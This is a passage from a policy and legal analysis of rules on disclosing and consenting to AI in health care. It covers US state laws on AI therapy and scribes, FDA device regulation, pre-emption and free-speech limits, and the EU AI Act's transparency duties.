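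The caller must say at the start which business is responsible for the call, but "This is Lakeside Clinic" is enough, even if the voice sounds like a nurse. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated voices, but it had not adopted the proposal by late 2025. The consent rule also applies only to calls the clinic makes, so it doesn't cover patients' calls to MUSC Health's pharmacy line.

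State law covers some of what federal law leaves out. Utah's rule for high-risk interactions and California's AB 3030 both apply to spoken conversations. In a state with no such rule, a patient may discuss her medication with an AI agent without learning that it isn't a person.

Patients can sue over calls made without consent, for $500 a call and up to $1,500 if the violation was willful or knowing. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the act, so a judge could disagree with the FCC about whether the act covers AI voices or when giving a phone number amounts to consent. Under the FCC's reading, though, a clinic can avoid these damages by recording consent on its intake form, without mentioning AI.

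## Consent rules and limits on AI in mental health care and recorded visits

Some states go beyond disclosure in mental health care by forbidding AI to conduct therapy and requiring therapists to get a client's permission before AI records a session. Illinois adopted these rules in August 2025, and Maine and Colorado followed with many of the same rules in 2026. For ordinary medical visits, Louisiana and Rhode Island require only a notice, although many health systems ask patients for permission anyway.

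### What Illinois allows and forbids

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) lets therapists use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. They may also use it for "supplementary support," which includes writing therapy notes and finding referrals. The therapist stays fully responsible for whatever the AI produces.

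AI may not take part in "therapeutic communication," which includes reassuring a distressed client. It also may not make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions or mental states. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

An Illinois therapist probably can't use AI to draft a sympathetic reply to a client who writes that she has been crying all weekend, even if the therapist checks and approves it, because supplementary support excludes tasks that involve therapeutic communication. In California, a licensed provider's approval would remove the need to label the reply. The Illinois therapist could argue that the act only stops AI from "directly" interacting with clients, and that a message she approved and sent is her own. But she would still have to show that drafting it was a permitted kind of support.

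Therapists need consent only when they use AI with a session they record or transcribe. The therapist must first give the client written notice of the AI use and its specific purpose. The client must then agree in writing, which can be electronic, and can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms that mention AI among unrelated matters, such as those in a clinic's intake packet, doesn't count as consent.

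The act doesn't require a therapist to get consent or mention the AI when she types up a session from memory and asks AI to turn her notes into a formal record. The software may receive the same private facts either way.

The act also doesn't cover physicians (American Medical Association, *State Legislative Activity*, 2025). A psychiatrist can therefore record a session without following the act's consent rule, but a psychologist can't.

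The act bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It exempts peer support, religious counseling, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. The ban may not cover a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which its maker doesn't sell as therapy. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, based partly on the harm caused. The act doesn't give clients a right to sue.

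### Nevada and the laws of 2026

The table compares Illinois with five other states. Nevada's entry follows the American Medical Association's summary, and the entries for 2026 follow Manatt Health's.

| State and start date | What the law bars | What needs consent | What the client must learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | AI therapy without a licensed professional; AI that communicates therapeutically, decides independently, detects emotions or writes unreviewed treatment plans | AI support with a session that the therapist records or transcribes | The use of AI and its specific purpose |
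| Nevada, 2025 | AI services that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided them; claims that AI can provide such care | No consent rule in the summary | No required content in the summary |
| Maine, July 2026 | AI that communicates therapeutically, decides independently or writes unreviewed treatment plans | AI support with a session that the therapist records or transcribes | The use of AI, its purpose, and how the session data is stored, retained, used for training and deleted |
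| Colorado, August 2026 | The same as Maine | AI recording or transcription of a session | The use of AI and its specific purpose |
| Rhode Island, June 2026 | No ban in the summary | AI companions, or tools that simulate emotional attachment, when the provider records or transcribes a session | The use of AI and its specific purpose |
| Vermont, June 2026 | Mental health services offered to the public without a professional, except in approved research | No consent rule | No required content |

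Maine's form is the most useful to clients because it covers what happens to the recording after the session. In Illinois or Colorado, a therapist could comply by writing "I use AI to prepare my notes" without mentioning that the software company keeps the audio.

Rhode Island's consent rule applies to AI companions that assist with therapeutic communication, a use that Illinois forbids even with consent. It doesn't seem to cover ordinary ambient scribes, which aren't designed to simulate emotional attachment.

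Vermont lets mental health professionals use AI tools that comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, if they review and approve the services. They may also prescribe or recommend software that qualifies as a medical device. A separate Colorado law, effective in January 2027, stops insurers from paying for psychotherapy performed by AI.

Arizona will have the broadest consent rule. Silverboard and colleagues report that from January 2027 its behavioral health professionals must obtain and document informed consent before providing any service that involves AI. The rule would apparently cover a therapist who pastes typed notes into a chatbot.

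According to Manatt Health, Texas issued requirements in 2026 that behavior analysts, who treat people with autism, among others, personally check AI-assisted treatment materials and record that check in the client's file. California's rules on reviewed messages don't require such a record.

### California's vetoed bill

California nearly joined these states in 2026 with SB 903. According to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), the bill would have required therapists to get consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session or to screen people for whether they needed therapy. It would also have barred companies from advertising companion chatbots as psychotherapy. Its cosponsors included associations of psychologists and family therapists and a union of health care workers, according to a California Senate press release. The state's Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the July version only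 if it was amended further.

The bill began as a close copy of the Illinois act, and one version had the same title. According to a California Legislature analysis, that version specified that patients who refused AI would keep their rights to care. The Illinois act has no such provision.

Later amendments gave human review a larger role, as they had in AB 3030 two years earlier. An earlier draft would have barred therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, but the final bill would have allowed both if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result.

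The Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 to 1 and the Senate gave final approval by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30, the day he signed AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he also vetoed AB 2575, which dealt partly with protecting clinicians who overrule decision support software.

California's AB 1979 will stop the organizations it covers from letting AI perform licensed work independently, which probably includes psychotherapy. But its list of covered organizations doesn't include psychologists who practice alone. An older California law requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and patients have sued over AI recordings made without it. That law doesn't require a therapist to explain what the AI will do with the recording.

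### Notices for ordinary visits

Outside mental health care, Rhode Island has required providers since June 22, 2026, to notify patients when AI records or documents a visit, and Louisiana has required the same since August 1. Both states generally let one person in a conversation record it without telling the other, so doctors there might not have had to tell patients they were recording before these laws.

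These notices are more useful than the general notice in Texas because they concern a particular visit. A patient who learns that AI is recording can ask the doctor to switch it off, or can leave out something she doesn't want on file. However, Manatt Health describes both laws as requiring notice, not consent, so the doctor may be free to keep recording.

### How patients answer when clinicians ask

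Most health systems that ask patients for permission to use an AI scribe do so out loud at the visit, according to a review of public documents in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also observed and interviewed 18 NYU Langone clinicians who were trying out a scribe, and surveyed 103 of the health system's patients who had experience with one.

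More detail made patients less willing to consent. Of the 103 patients, 84 (81.6%) consented when given a brief description of the scribe, but 57 (55.3%) did when given details about its AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

That drop may overstate what would happen in a clinic. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to one description or the other, and people who get a second, longer explanation may suspect there is something to worry about. Refusing in an online survey is also easier than refusing a doctor. The patients were 37 on average, and four in five had finished college.

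Actual refusals can be far rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a Kaiser Permanente report in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused, across more than 2.5 million uses of scribes. Kaiser told patients about the recording through signs or verbally. A patient who says nothing after seeing a sign counts as accepting, while the NYU patients had to give an answer.

Patients may also agree because refusing is awkward. One NYU physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Some clinicians didn't use the scribe with patients if they had a "gut feeling" that those patients would dislike it, so a low refusal rate could leave out the patients most likely to refuse.

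A larger survey suggests that some patients who accept recording at the visit are reluctant about it. At Stanford, clinicians had to tell patients about the recording beforehand, and patients could decline. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,202 of the patients whose visits an AI scribe had recorded. About 74% wanted their clinician to use it again, 19% did not, and the rest left the question blank.

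Some of that 19% may have objected only after they saw the result. The survey's response rate is unknown, and about 60% of respondents were 70 or older. Still, all of these patients had a recorded visit, so even a real option to decline doesn't guarantee that only willing patients take part.

Neither study tested whether patients understood what they had agreed to. They may not have, since many of the NYU clinicians were unsure how the vendor stored the data. Almost all of the patients (at least 96% on each point) thought it was important to know how the audio would be used, where it would go and who could hear it, but the laws in Illinois and Colorado don't clearly require therapists to tell them.

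Clinics that want more patients to accept scribes therefore have a reason to keep the explanation short. Maine's law reduces that incentive by requiring therapists to explain storage and training. Patients there may refuse more often than patients in Colorado, and they would be better informed when they do.

Knowing about a recorder can also change what patients say. In the NYU survey, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 41% when discussing sexual health and 52% when discussing illegal activity. If a patient hides her drug use because of the scribe, her doctor might prescribe a medication that interacts dangerously with it. A notice alone could cause that harm, but patients can speak freely if they can have the scribe turned off for five minutes. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that patients could accept AI for routine visits but not for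 mental health assessments. They also recommend telling patients before the visit and asking again just before it starts.

### Notice, permission or a ban

The main safety advantage of consent over a message label is that a patient who refuses AI doesn't have to catch its mistakes later. A label helps only if she notices an error in the message. But she has to decide whether to consent before anyone knows if the AI will make a mistake, and refusing may not make her safer, because a tired doctor writing up a visit from memory can also leave out an allergy.

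Consent also gives a patient a real choice only if she can get similar care without AI. With AI scribes she usually can, because the doctor can type the note instead. That could change if clinics come to depend on scribes and shorten appointments, because the doctor's typing might then take up half of a ten-minute visit for a patient who refused.

Illinois requires consent to be "freely given" and "voluntary," which arguably bars providers from turning away clients who refuse. An explicit right to continued care, like the one in the earlier version of SB 903, would protect those clients more reliably.

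Patients who refuse AI therapy may get no care. A woman facing a four-month wait for a therapist may sign any consent form a chatbot shows her, and if she is severely depressed, she may be unable to judge the chatbot's risks. Supporters of bans can point out that a ban protects her whether or not she reads the form. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) refers to "tragic outcomes" in some cases where companion chatbots purported to give therapeutic advice.

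The best argument against a ban is that it could limit access to support. The same committee analysis links people's use of AI for help to an overburdened mental health system. Someone on a waiting list who can't use a chatbot built for therapy may turn to a general one that the ban doesn't cover, which carries many of the same risks and possibly has fewer safeguards. No one appears to have measured how often this has happened since Illinois passed its law, or whether the law has prevented any injuries.

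The Illinois law's stated aims also include "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioral health providers (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). Critics can reasonably ask whether the law bans more than safety requires, especially since it has no exception for research, though it may still protect clients as well as jobs.

Vermont also bans companies from selling unsupervised AI therapy, but its law has fewer drawbacks because researchers can still test such therapy in approved studies and professionals can recommend medical device software to their patients. If trials showed that an AI therapist was safe for mild anxiety, legislators would have evidence for relaxing the ban. Utah is more permissive and allows mental health chatbots under rules on disclosure, privacy and advertising.

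Consent suits the recording of visits because the doctor can switch off the AI scribe and patients know best what they want kept off the record. It is poorly suited to AI therapy when patients have no other care, since they can't assess its quality in advance and have little power to refuse. A ban on unsupervised AI therapy, with an exception for research, is easier to defend than a consent form.

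## US federal rules on medical devices, and the limits on state law

No general federal rule requires clinics to tell patients when AI writes to them. But if software that advises patients counts as a medical device, its maker must meet Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements, often before selling it. Device regulation protects patients mainly by making companies test their products, and notices to patients play a small part. Federal law can also limit state disclosure requirements, either through pre-emption, where federal law displaces state law, or through the constitutional protection of free speech.

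### When software for patients is a device

Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Regulators infer that intention from the product's advertising, labeling and design, so two apps built on the same language model can differ in legal status.

In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the exclusion, which applies only if the software meets all of these conditions:

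1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from a test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives her recommendations.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation herself, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is therefore still a device. The statute mentions only professionals, apparently because it requires that the user be able to review the recommendation independently. Most patients, unlike pharmacists, can't compare a suggested dose with the guideline behind it. One of FDA's examples is an app that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin from her blood sugar, her food and the exercise she plans. It is a device because the patient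 is the user and because she needs the answer too soon for anyone to check it.

FDA cites automation bias as a reason that professionals must be able to review the software's reasoning, and warns that the bias gets worse when a decision is urgent. But the exclusion from device regulation depends on whether the software makes review possible, and nobody has to measure whether professionals actually review it. California's human-review exemption has a similar weakness.

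### Portal drafts and wellness apps

A tool that drafts patient portal messages usually falls outside device regulation because a clinician receives the draft. The closest example in FDA's guidance is software that helps a professional prepare a patient's discharge papers by gathering possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up steps. FDA doesn't consider that software a device if the professional can review the basis for its suggestions.

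Some drafts may not qualify for the exclusion. A draft telling a patient to stop a drug is a specific treatment directive, which the exclusion doesn't cover. However, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Chest pain may be too urgent to allow independent review of a draft. FDA recommends that the software identify the information it used, flag missing data and describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it. A nurse who receives a draft without this information has little basis for judging it.

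If the clinic instead sends the same text automatically, software that tells the patient to stop the drug would very likely be a device, because the recommendation goes straight to her. However, FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some lower-risk products. In California, a nurse's approval can remove the need for an AI label on the message, and the plan to have a nurse approve every draft also helps keep the software outside federal device rules.

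Wellness apps avoid device regulation for a different reason. Under *General Wellness* (2026), FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. Their makers can mention certain diseases, such as type 2 diabetes, if experts generally accept that healthy habits help with them. The table applies both sets of guidance.

| What the software does | Would FDA regulate it as a device? | Main reason |
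|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reply about a routine refill for a nurse to edit | Probably not | A professional receives the draft and has time to check it |
| Tells a patient how much insulin to take with lunch | Yes | The patient receives the recommendation |
| Coaches breathing exercises that may help people live well with migraine | No | It promotes a healthy habit and carries little risk |
| Claims to treat an anxiety disorder | Yes | Its maker claims to treat a disease |

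Companies can have a reason to tell users less if they want their products regulated as wellness products rather than medical devices. A wristband that estimates blood pressure may suggest that its wearer see a professional. But according to FDA, the suggestion can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A user who reads "an evaluation may be helpful" may not realize how soon she should get one.

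General chatbots such as ChatGPT do not currently fall under FDA's oversight, according to MedTech Dive, although many people ask them about symptoms. Other companies are limiting themselves to administrative tools until FDA clarifies what it expects. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer the outlet interviewed, described most generative AI products as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space."

### What device makers have to tell patients

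FDA recommends that makers of AI devices explain their devices to users, but it has not required anyone to tell each patient that AI is in use. Its January 2025 draft guidance asks companies to tell the agency, in their applications, that a device uses AI and how. The draft also recommends giving users, who include patients and caregivers, important information where they will need it, for example in an on-screen warning about a risk. An insulin app could warn a patient that a reading looks unreliable just before it suggests a dose. Unlike most AI labels, this warning would give the patient something to act on, because she could test again.

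FDA guidance doesn't bind companies, and this document is still a draft. The head of FDA's device center said in April 2026 that the center planned to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported, but the final version is on the lower-priority "B-list" of FDA's agenda.

Once software is a regulated device, federal law generally requires its maker to control its quality, keep its labeling truthful and report certain injuries and malfunctions to FDA. The injury reports could be especially valuable for AI that writes to patients, because nobody appears to count the harmful messages that get past clinicians. The maker of a tool that drafts patient portal messages doesn't have to file these reports if the tool isn't a device.

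FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI. Under the approach in its August 2026 discussion paper, risk would depend on how far the software directs or takes an action and on what happens if the output is wrong. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not settle which generative AI products are devices. The comment period closed on October 19, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

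One proposal in the paper would let language model companies voluntarily give FDA information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their own applications. FDA would keep the information confidential, according to MedTech Dive. It could help reviewers find a flaw in a model, but patients would never see the information.

### UpDoc and its FDA record

A device clearance may reveal little about a product's use of AI, as with UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. On June 25, 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that FDA had cleared the first medical device software "that uses patient-facing large language models." FDA (2025) had issued the clearance on December 23, 2025, after finding the app substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients operate by keypad.

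A clinician chooses the patient's insulin, her starting and maximum doses, her blood sugar target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports her readings, meals, symptoms and doses by typing, chatting or speaking, and the software applies the clinician's rules to calculate the next dose. By default, it can change a dose by at most 20%. If she reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

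Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose. This prevents the model from inventing a dose, but it could still pass the wrong number to the algorithm. If a patient says her blood sugar is 118 and the software records 180, a correct calculation could give too high a dose. Reading the number back to her would be a better safeguard than reminding her that she is talking to AI.

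The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but it did no clinical testing. The clearance is therefore not evidence that patients who talk to UpDoc control their diabetes better. The lack of clinical testing doesn't mean that UpDoc is unsafe, since the patient's own clinician sets the rules and the app closely resembles a product already on the market.

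Neither the clearance documents nor FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions AI or a language model. They call the conversational part the "UpDoc Agent" and classify the product as a drug dose calculator. The summary describes how the company will notify users of later software changes, through notes in the app and updated instructions. It doesn't describe any notice that the patient is talking to AI, though the app may well provide one.

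FDA's parent department doesn't seem to share the company's view of the clearance. After the August discussion paper, a department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Perhaps the agency regards UpDoc as a calculator that lets users enter data through conversation. A patient who looked up the FDA record would not learn that UpDoc uses a language model.

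State law could fill this gap. A California clinic that used UpDoc to communicate with patients would probably need to include AB 3030's disclaimer. The exemption for human-reviewed messages probably wouldn't apply, because approving a treatment plan isn't the same as reading each AI-generated message.

### Advice on AI therapy

FDA's outside advisers have supported telling patients that a therapist is AI, but doubted that reminders are enough. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) summarizes a meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee on November 6, 2025. FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical prescription app that uses a language model to treat adults with major depression who are not in therapy.

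Members of the FDA advisory committee wanted the labeling to state explicitly that the user is interacting with AI, and to explain the app's purpose and limits, its privacy terms, what happens in an emergency, and the risks of excessive use. Most state chatbot laws require far less, only a one-sentence disclosure that the chatbot is AI. The committee's views are only advice to FDA.

Several people at the meeting questioned how effective reminders can be. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that patients often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders can't overcome automation bias on their own and that regulators may have to limit what the software is allowed to do. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research nonprofit, doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings. She also criticized the distinction between wellness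 and treatment, arguing that a vulnerable user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis. None of them presented a trial of reminders, so these are informed opinions.

The committee put more weight on evidence and monitoring. For the prescription app, it wanted trials that compared the AI with more than a waiting list and measured how often the AI missed danger signs. It saw much greater risk in an app that diagnosed and treated depression without a clinician, and was very uncomfortable with any such use by children and adolescents.

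FDA has since created the TEMPO pilot, which lets participating companies collect real-world data from patients using their products without the usual authorization before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent, MedTech Dive reports. Patients may get help sooner this way, but they will be using the product before anyone has fully established its risks, so it is especially important that they know this as well as that the voice is AI.

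### Information for hospitals

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, requires companies that sell certified health record software to give hospitals and clinicians details about the predictive decision support they supply with it. The Department of Health and Human Services finalized the rule in December 2023. The details include the tool's intended use, the data behind it, its known limits, and how its developers tested its accuracy and fairness. The rule can cover language models that support decisions, but probably not a tool that only words appointment reminders.

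A hospital can act on this information in ways that a patient can't, as it can with the documentation that Pieces Technologies had to give its customers in Texas. For example, a children's hospital can decline to switch on a tool that the developer tested only on adults.

In December 2025 the department proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements, which it compared to "model cards," the summaries that developers publish about their models. Companies still have to provide the information unless the department has made the removal final, which is uncertain. The removal wouldn't affect notice to patients, which HTI-1 never required, but hospitals would lose a standard way to compare tools. California's SB 503 will replace some of that information from January 2027.

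### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. It also required the Department of Commerce to identify such laws by March 11, 2026, including any that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so clinics must still follow California's and Utah's mandates unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them.

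By mid-2026 the order had produced little direct action. Manatt Health reported that Commerce had not published its list and that the Justice Department had acted only against Colorado. Manatt's *The Six AI Policy Issues From Q1 That Matter Most* (2026) describes the White House's efforts against state rules as having "varying success."

Congress could limit state law much further. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks and would pre-empt state laws on the development of AI models. Laws on how people use AI would apparently survive. California's rule on labelling AI messages should be safe, because it governs what clinics send to patients rather than how companies train models.

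Chatbot laws are harder to classify as regulating use or development. A rule requiring a chatbot to say that it isn't human seems to regulate its use. But a company might argue that a state's crisis-detection rule regulates development if the company can reliably detect suicidal users only by retraining its model. These protections would depend heavily on the final wording of any federal act.

Federal device law pre-empts state safety or effectiveness requirements that differ from, or add to, the federal requirements for a medical device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that this generally doesn't displace state law for devices that FDA cleared because they resembled older ones. UpDoc reached the market that way, so a state could probably still require clinics to disclose its AI. Pre-emption is stronger for devices that have gone through FDA's full approval process,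 and it can also affect injured patients' claims against the makers of those devices. Even then, a general duty on clinics to disclose AI may survive because it doesn't single out any device.

### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado weakened its own AI law before any court struck it down. The 2024 act, SB 205, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to guard against discrimination in important decisions, including those about health care. According to Manatt Health, Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the act violated free speech and equal protection, was too vague, and unlawfully burdened interstate commerce. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, arguing that the act would make developers take race and sex into account. Three days later, a federal court put enforcement on hold.

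On May 14 the legislature passed a replacement. It drops the developers' duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination and the requirement that organizations assess the impact of the AI they use. A company can now generally notify people through a prominent post on its public website, without telling each person affected. The lawsuit and the executive order added pressure to an effort already under way. The governor had asked for changes when he signed the original act, legislators had tried to revise it in 2025, and a working group he convened that October had unanimously proposed a replacement.

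The new law exempts most health care organizations because it excludes entities that HIPAA covers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. HIPAA covers nearly every provider that bills insurers electronically. The exemption doesn't apply when the organization uses AI for employment decisions or to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance. A Colorado hospital that uses AI to decide which patients see a specialist first therefore doesn't have to notify them under this law. If it uses AI to decide who gets help with a bill, the law applies, but a patient might have to find the notice on the hospital's website. The law also exempts medical devices that FDA regulates.

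The federal rules that might justify these exemptions address problems other than disclosure. HIPAA governs the privacy of health information and doesn't require a hospital to disclose that AI influenced a decision. The FDA can review whether a device works without patients being told that it uses AI, as UpDoc's record shows. Colorado's separate laws on therapy and chatbots still require some of the missing disclosure.

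### Whether a state can compel the label

A clinic could challenge a disclosure mandate under the First Amendment because the mandate compels it to speak. Courts are often skeptical of laws that compel speech, but they apply a more lenient test to some business disclosures. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. Under this test, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a business's own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

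The Court showed the limits of that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned two notices that California required from pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion. In one, licensed centers had to tell women about state programs that offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the easier test to this notice because it described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and because abortion is controversial.

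California required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. Although this was a plain fact about their own services, the Court sided with the centers because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice was burdensome. A center might have to include the 29-word notice in every advertisement, in as many as 13 languages.

California's message label would probably satisfy these requirements. "This message was generated by AI" is short, true and about the clinic's own message. The state's weakest point would be its evidence of harm, since the legislative committee's example was hypothetical. The state would do better to argue that the label prevents deception, because research that Hu and colleagues describe suggests that people often can't tell AI text from human text.

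A clinic could reply that the human-review exemption undermines this argument, because patients who receive approved AI drafts can be just as wrong about who wrote them. The state's best answer is that a nurse who approves a draft adopts it as her own, so patients are right to believe that the advice comes from their care team. This answer is weaker if the nurse barely read the draft.

The *Zauderer* test also may not apply, because that case involved advertising and a portal message is part of a patient's care. In *NIFLA*, the Court declined to give professionals' speech less protection as a category, but it accepted rules on professional conduct that incidentally affect speech, such as informed consent requirements. A rule requiring a label on treatment advice could qualify. The argument would be weaker for a message that only explains a normal test result, because the patient has no treatment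 to decide on.

Small changes in wording could make a mandate easier to challenge. A state that required clinics to call AI messages "unreliable" would be forcing them to state an opinion that many clinicians dispute. The Texas notice could be inaccurate if a provider had to tell patients they were interacting with AI when they never encountered it. Frequent reminders from companion chatbots are accurate but more burdensome than a single line at the top of a message, and the chatbots' operators could point to the lack of evidence that the reminders help.

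No court appears to have decided such a challenge to a clinical message label. Hospitals have little reason to bring one, because a lawsuit would cost far more than adding a sentence. In California, they can also avoid the label by having a clinician approve the message. Chatbot companies have more at stake, and some are willing to sue, as xAI did in Colorado.

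## National rules outside the United States

The European Union, South Korea and China require disclosure under general AI laws, while the United Kingdom and Australia rely mostly on guidance for health organizations and professionals. These laws mainly cover software that interacts directly with people. A doctor who checks an AI draft and sends it under her own name usually doesn't have to mention the AI, although under Australia's guidance she should tell the patient.

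### The EU's duty on chatbots

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that interact directly with people to be built so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Article 50* includes an exception where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect."

The duty falls on the system's provider, the organization that develops it, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A hospital that builds its own chatbot is a provider, but if it uses a software company's branded chatbot, it is a "deployer" and the company has to build in the notice. California's AB 3030 instead puts the duty on the clinic, regardless of who made the software.

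A chatbot for patients will rarely qualify for the exception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit it to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. Providers can't rely on it if the public can use the system and the users include children, elderly people or others who may find the AI harder to recognize. A diagnostic tool that only trained health professionals use qualifies.

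One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including health advice. It doesn't say how often they should appear, and it warns of "banner blindness," the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it.

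Some notices that are probably lawful in the United States would fail this test. The Commission rejects general statements such as "Services on this website use AI," a sentence similar to one a Texas clinic can print on its intake form. It also rejects disclosures that appear only in terms and conditions or behind a link.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. The Commission approved their content on July 20, 2026, and had posted translations by November.

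### An AI draft under a doctor's name

Article 50 probably doesn't require a notice on a portal message that a doctor has checked and sent. The duty covers only direct interaction, and the Commission excludes AI text when the people who are the patient's main contacts have "properly reviewed and sent" it. It adds that the possibility of human review is not enough, so a hospital can't avoid the notice by giving a nurse the power to step in while the software answers on its own.

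The guidelines don't define "properly" in that passage, but they define human review for a separate exemption covering published text. Under that definition, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or giving "cursory editorial approval" doesn't count. If regulators applied the same standard to portal messages, a doctor who approved a draft after a glance would not have reviewed it properly. California's exemption for reviewed messages has no such definition.

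Even then, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for the missing notice. A hospital that uses another company's drafting tool is a deployer, and this part of Article 50 binds only providers. A doctor employed by the hospital doesn't count as a separate deployer. The software company could answer that it designed the tool for professionals and had no control over how carefully they read the drafts. A regulator would have a better case against a company whose product encouraged users to approve drafts in bulk.

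Deployers must label AI text only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include public health. A hospital would therefore need to label an unreviewed AI article about measles on its website. The rule would not cover a letter telling one patient to change her heart medication, because the Commission says that private professional correspondence isn't published.

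The rule for video is stricter. Suppose a hospital uses AI to create a video of a surgeon explaining knee replacements, and the surgeon approves every word. The video is likely to be a deepfake under the act, because viewers would wrongly believe that she recorded it. The hospital would have to disclose the AI, since the exemption for human review covers only text. It would not have to tell patients about the AI if she approved the same words in a letter.

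### Marks that software can read

Providers of generative AI must also mark its output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. This duty has no exemption for human review, so it appears to cover drafts of portal messages even when a person reviews them. The Commission exempts some technical output that stays inside an organization, but that exemption doesn't fit a draft meant for a patient.

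Patients can't see these marks. The provider has to make a detection tool available, and a patient who already suspected that AI was involved could in principle run her doctor's message through it. But the mark might not survive the doctor's edits or the transfer into the portal. The act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible.

According to the Commission, an ambient scribe's plain transcript of a visit doesn't need to be marked as AI-generated, but an AI summary does. In either case, Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell patients about the scribe, because they aren't conversing with it.

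### Dates and penalties

EU amendments known as the digital omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the rules on high-risk AI but kept the original date for the chatbot notice.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
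| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes, and unreviewed published text on matters of public interest | Deployer | August 2, 2026 |
| Tell people that certain high-risk AI is helping to make decisions about them | Deployer | December 2, 2027 |

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the marking and labeling duties. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the code came out on June 10, 2026, and that the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged it adequate in July. The code doesn't cover the notice that a chatbot must give, so makers of health chatbots have only the guidelines to follow.

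Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides how far public bodies can be fined, including the many European hospitals that are public. Anyone can complain to the national authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. Fines don't compensate patients, who would have to seek compensation under national negligence law or the EU's product liability rules.

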